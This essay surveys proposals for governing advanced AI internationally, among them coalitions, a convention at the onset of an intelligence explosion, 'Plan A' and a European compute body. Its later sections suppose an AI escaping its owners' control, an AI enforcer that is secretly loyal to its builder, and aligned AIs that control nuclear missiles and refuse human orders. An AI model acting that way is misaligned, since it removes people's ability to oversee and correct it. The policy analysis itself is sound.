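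If Britain secretly trained a forbidden model, the United States could cut off its supply of chips, much as it withheld support for the pound in 1956. If the United States trained one, its partners could hold back Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese processors, but they also rely on American protection. Enforcement would therefore work well against every member except the strongest. Amodei wrote in a January 2026 essay, reported by The Decoder, that democracies should use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries. Partners could appeal to that principle if Washington broke it, but they could not make it stop. Current Affairs objects that the strategy divides the world too simply into good democracies and bad autocracies.

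The philosopher William MacAskill proposes a more detailed coalition in an article that Forethought's *Articles by William MacAskill* dates to 26 January 2026. Its founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, along with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the chip supply. They would invest in a single project, ban frontier training outside it and vote in proportion to their shares. Other countries in good standing would also receive shares, and the rest would lose all trade in AI. A government with more than half the shares could outvote everyone else. If the United States held only 40 per cent, its eight partners could outvote it by voting together, but it could still seize any data centres on American soil.

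The physicist Max Tegmark rejects the entente in *The Hopium Wars*, arguing that if the United States and China race to AGI, "the only winners will be machines". He argues that nobody knows how to control AGI, so the coalition would be hurrying to build something that could defeat its own members as well as China. He wants each country to impose safety standards on its own companies and build AI tools that people can control.

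Who is right depends largely on how long alignment takes. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who leads the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that it will very probably take more than three months, and that human researchers working without AI might need over a decade. If so, a lead of six to nine months is far too short to make the winner safe. Someone who expects alignment to be quick has more reason to favour the entente. Tegmark's alternative also has a weakness, because a government will hold its companies back for long only if it fears losing control of AI or believes its rival will hold back too.

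### A convention at the start of an intelligence explosion

MacAskill's other proposal, *A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion*, leaves most of the rules until later. Governments would define in advance the point at which AI begins to speed up its own development dramatically. A panel of experts, guided by technical tests and economic indicators, would decide when that point had arrived. The United States would promise beforehand to stop frontier development for a month from that day and to host a convention. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably stopped too and did not steal models.

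The delegates would draft treaties on further AI development, new weapons, resources in space, and ways to protect democracy once governments no longer need human soldiers and police. They could extend the month if necessary, and they would have better AI advisers than anyone has today.

MacAskill accepts that the United States would probably still make the final decisions under the plan, as it wrote most of the UN Charter. That makes the plan more acceptable to the US government. A country more than a month ahead in AI could pause for a month without losing its lead, and in return its rivals would have less reason to steal its models, disrupt its supplies or attack it.

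A country that cheated could gain a lot in that month. If AI had already made its research ten times as fast, a month of secret work would be worth ten months at the old pace. The other countries would still have remedies, because the panel MacAskill proposes would act while threats to withhold equipment, steal models or even retaliate with nuclear weapons were still effective. A year later those threats might no longer work, and the United States could ignore treaties it had signed. MacAskill replies that it might comply anyway, or that the treaties could require all further development to take place in an international project, where foreign staff would at least notice a violation early.

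Timing is the other difficulty. The convention would meet too late if an intelligence explosion took only days, and a panel that declared an explosion too early would waste its best chance. One reader of the proposal suspects that some governments would make generous promises because they didn't expect to have to keep them.

### Plan A

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is much more specific. It sets out, year by year, a deal between the United States and China that its authors call Plan A and describe as "a recommendation, not a prediction". Axios' *First look* (2026) reported its release on 9 July 2026. The main steps are these:

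1. Around 2030 the two governments declare where their AI chips are, and the world stops training new models while they negotiate.
2. The two governments jointly control the supply of new chips and move existing ones into data centres that each side can audit. The authors expect to account for 98.5 per cent of chips.
3. Training resumes below a ceiling that both countries raise together. Companies publish their research methods but not their model weights.
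4. In the mid-2030s both countries stop at AI roughly as able as the best human experts, and use it to work on alignment for as long as necessary.
5. Once they are confident that the AI is aligned, in about 2040, they give it control over a few critical decisions and allow superintelligence.

*Plan A* argues for this over a complete halt because any treaty is unlikely to last for many decades. It also estimates that a secret project using the missing 1.5 per cent of chips would need more than ten years to become dangerous, so the world should be able to finish its safety work before then. Nate Soares of MIRI, who favours a halt, expects people who study alignment with AI's help to reach wrong answers. But he thinks the attempt might produce evidence that persuades leaders to stop altogether, according to Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*.

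Other countries would get access to the AI, data centres on their territory and a share of the new wealth, but little say. Scott Alexander, a writer who contributed to the plan, calls them "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers" in *Introducing Plan A*. Kokotajlo says that each country would regulate its own companies, with no single global regulator. A joint consortium would still have to decide which published methods were too dangerous to use, and a critic complains in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* that the plan has no actual procedure for making decisions. A commenter on that post doubts that other democracies would have any influence, since China would object to any arrangement that let them outvote it.

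#### If one side cheats

Under Plan A, neither the United States nor China could veto its own punishment, because each could disable or destroy the other's computers. *A short summary of AI 2040* puts China's new data centres in Canada and America's in Mongolia, where the rival's forces could easily reach them. Chips would also stop working without regular coded messages from the other side. If the United States secretly resumed development, China could withhold the messages and destroy the American sites. The summary calls this "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction". Kyle Corbitt, quoted by Zvi, can't imagine Canadian voters agreeing to host thousands of Chinese data centres on the grounds that the United States could easily attack their country.

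Tom Davidson doubts that China would carry out the threat. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, he points out that governments would hold back better software while computing power grew about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. *Plan A* estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. A government that spent several days checking the evidence and debating what to do could lose everything.

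China would have good reasons to hesitate before destroying the data centres on both sides. Suppose it puts the loss from an AI catastrophe at 100, the loss from American dominance at 30 and the loss from the destruction at 40. Suppose also that the destruction would certainly end the American project. China should then go ahead if it thinks the project has more than a 14 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. If the loss from the destruction is 60, the threshold rises to 43 per cent. Davidson expects this loss to grow, because the two countries would also have to destroy the chip factories and robots that could rebuild the data centres, and eventually most of the physical economy. The deal's main threat would therefore become less credible the longer the deal succeeded.

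China would also come out of the destruction relatively weaker. By 2040 it would have more than half as much compute as the United States, but the United States has a ten-to-one advantage in the older chips that both countries would keep in storage.

Davidson is sympathetic to Plan A but would start by limiting hardware and improving software slowly. With fewer chips, an intelligence explosion would take longer, giving governments more time to respond. But better software may produce models whose reasoning is harder for people to follow, and methods leak to secret projects more easily than chips do.

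The authors are not confident that Plan A would happen or last. Kokotajlo gives something like it a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman reports individual authors' estimates of 3 to 15 per cent. Friedman also reports their estimate of a roughly 48 per cent chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. At a constant rate, that is about 6 per cent a year. Friedman mainly objects that a scenario can't test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy needs.

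### A coalition begun by European states

Under Plan A, countries such as Britain, France and Japan would benefit but have almost no power. They could try to gain some by building frontier AI themselves. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), published at Oxford, proposes a partnership of such "bridge powers" and cites the physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents. The United States controls about 75 per cent of the world's AI compute, so the partners would start far behind. A second supplier would still give them an alternative, but it would not let them stop the first supplier's systems, just as Airbus has never been able to ground Boeing's aircraft.

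A bolder proposal, addressed to France, Britain and the EU in 2026, is for a few willing countries to set up a body to control compute. They would invite others, such as Canada, Japan and South Korea, and aim eventually to include the United States and China. The body would move most frontier compute to a few monitored sites in remote areas and develop AI there for all its members. The model is the European Coal and Steel Community, through which France, West Germany and four neighbours put coal and steel, two industries needed for war, under a joint authority. The six countries signed its treaty in 1951, only 11 months after France proposed it.

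The body could punish a cheat by cutting off its access to AI and then to compute. If the body failed to act, about 30 per cent of members could switch off the cheat's chips remotely. In a group of 20, that is six countries, so a cheat would need 14 allies to be safe. Poland and Hungary needed only each other to block EU sanctions. But any six members could also switch off an innocent country's chips, or threaten to do so in a trade dispute. Raising the threshold would reduce that danger but make cheats harder to punish.

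Getting the United States and China to join would be harder than writing the rules. Under the proposal, European governments would declare that developing AI beyond certain levels outside a joint framework threatened their security. If persuasion failed, they would impose trade restrictions, then turn to sabotage and, as a last resort, missile strikes on data centres, relying on French and British nuclear weapons to deter retaliation. This is the standoff that Hendrycks and colleagues described, with an added offer of membership, and it carries the same risk of escalation. Europeans would also have to threaten the United States, an ally that helps defend them. The proposal's author is unsure whether the approach would do more good than harm.

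European states could do the less dangerous parts anyway, such as bargaining together with Washington over chipmaking machines.

### Who guards the enforcer

Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb data centres when they detect a violation, without waiting for human approval. A state that cheated could then no longer hope that its rival's leaders would hesitate. But no human would be able to catch a false alarm, as Stanislav Petrov did in 1983.

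Even a very accurate system would make mistakes if it made enough decisions. If an AI enforcer checked 1,000 data centres every day and wrongly reported a violation in one check out of a million, it would have a 31 per cent chance of raising at least one false alarm each year. Requiring confirmation from a second, equally accurate system would reduce that chance to less than one in a million, but only if the two systems' errors were independent. The same faulty sensor or clever forgery could cause errors in both.

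The United States and China would also have to agree on who could turn the enforcer off. If either could do so alone, a country planning to cheat would turn it off first. If both had to agree, they would probably turn it off after an obvious false alarm, since neither would want a war. But if the enforcer began to favour one country, that country could refuse to turn it off.

Neither government would trust an enforcer the other had built, because it might be secretly loyal to its builder. Each could build its own and require both systems to agree before any attack, but a government that wanted to cheat could regain its veto by designing its system never to agree. The two governments would therefore have to build the enforcer together and let each side examine all of it, which would also help a cheating government look for weaknesses.

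If the member governments could not turn the enforcer off even by acting together, they would no longer be in charge. The AI would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, and the outcome would depend on whether it was aligned. Plan A ends with something close to this. In Alexander's account, people would still decide ordinary policy in 2040, but aligned AIs would control the nuclear missiles and could refuse an order to launch them. The reasoning is that human leaders would by then be more dangerous than the AI. That might be true if alignment were certain, but Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that he does not expect people to solve alignment in time. He would put the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15 per cent even if governments adopted Plan A.

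Governments could instead automate only the penalties they can reverse. AI might withhold the messages that keep a suspect's chips running, while people decided whether to destroy anything. A false alarm would then interrupt computing for a few days. This works only if a delay of a few days is safe, which is another reason not to build up so many chips that an intelligence explosion could finish in that time.

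### Why a leader would agree to be bound

All these designs except the European one rely on the United States to start them, so it has to want limits on its own power. In *After Victory* (2001), the political scientist G. John Ikenberry explained why a leading state might want them. A country that has just won a major war can dominate the others, withdraw, or create institutions that limit what it can do to them. Ikenberry calls the last choice *strategic restraint*. The leader takes less than it could, and weaker states accept its leadership because they have less reason to fear it. Leading willing states takes less effort than controlling conquered ones, and rules that suit the leader may survive after its strength declines.

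Ikenberry's main example is the United States after 1945, which tied itself to its allies through NATO and the new economic institutions. This restraint was real, but it was weakest where other states might have overruled the United States. The country has a veto in the Security Council, and its share of votes in the International Monetary Fund, about 16.5 per cent, is enough to block major decisions, which need 85 per cent.

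Advanced AI would weaken both of Ikenberry's reasons for restraint. Coercion becomes easier if machines do the enforcing, and a state that expects to stay dominant forever does not need rules to protect it later. But Kokotajlo points out that superintelligence, unlike nuclear weapons, could escape its owners' control or help a president become a dictator, so Americans have reasons to want a deal even if they are winning.

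A leader that expects to win alone has less to gain from sharing power. If joint control is worth 60 to it, sole dominance 100 and defeat nothing, it should share power when its chance of winning alone is 50 per cent. If that chance rises to 80 per cent, it should break away, unless the penalty for leaving is greater than 20. Its partners have to create that penalty early, while the leader still needs them. They could host its data centres or keep control of parts its chip factories can't replace.

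Kokotajlo compares the cooperation he wants to the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War, when officials who did not trust each other were in constant contact about a shared danger. That alliance broke down soon after Germany's defeat. In an alliance against misaligned AI, the shared danger would disappear once researchers solved alignment, and superintelligence would then be safe enough for one member to use against the others. The members would have to agree before then on who controls it.
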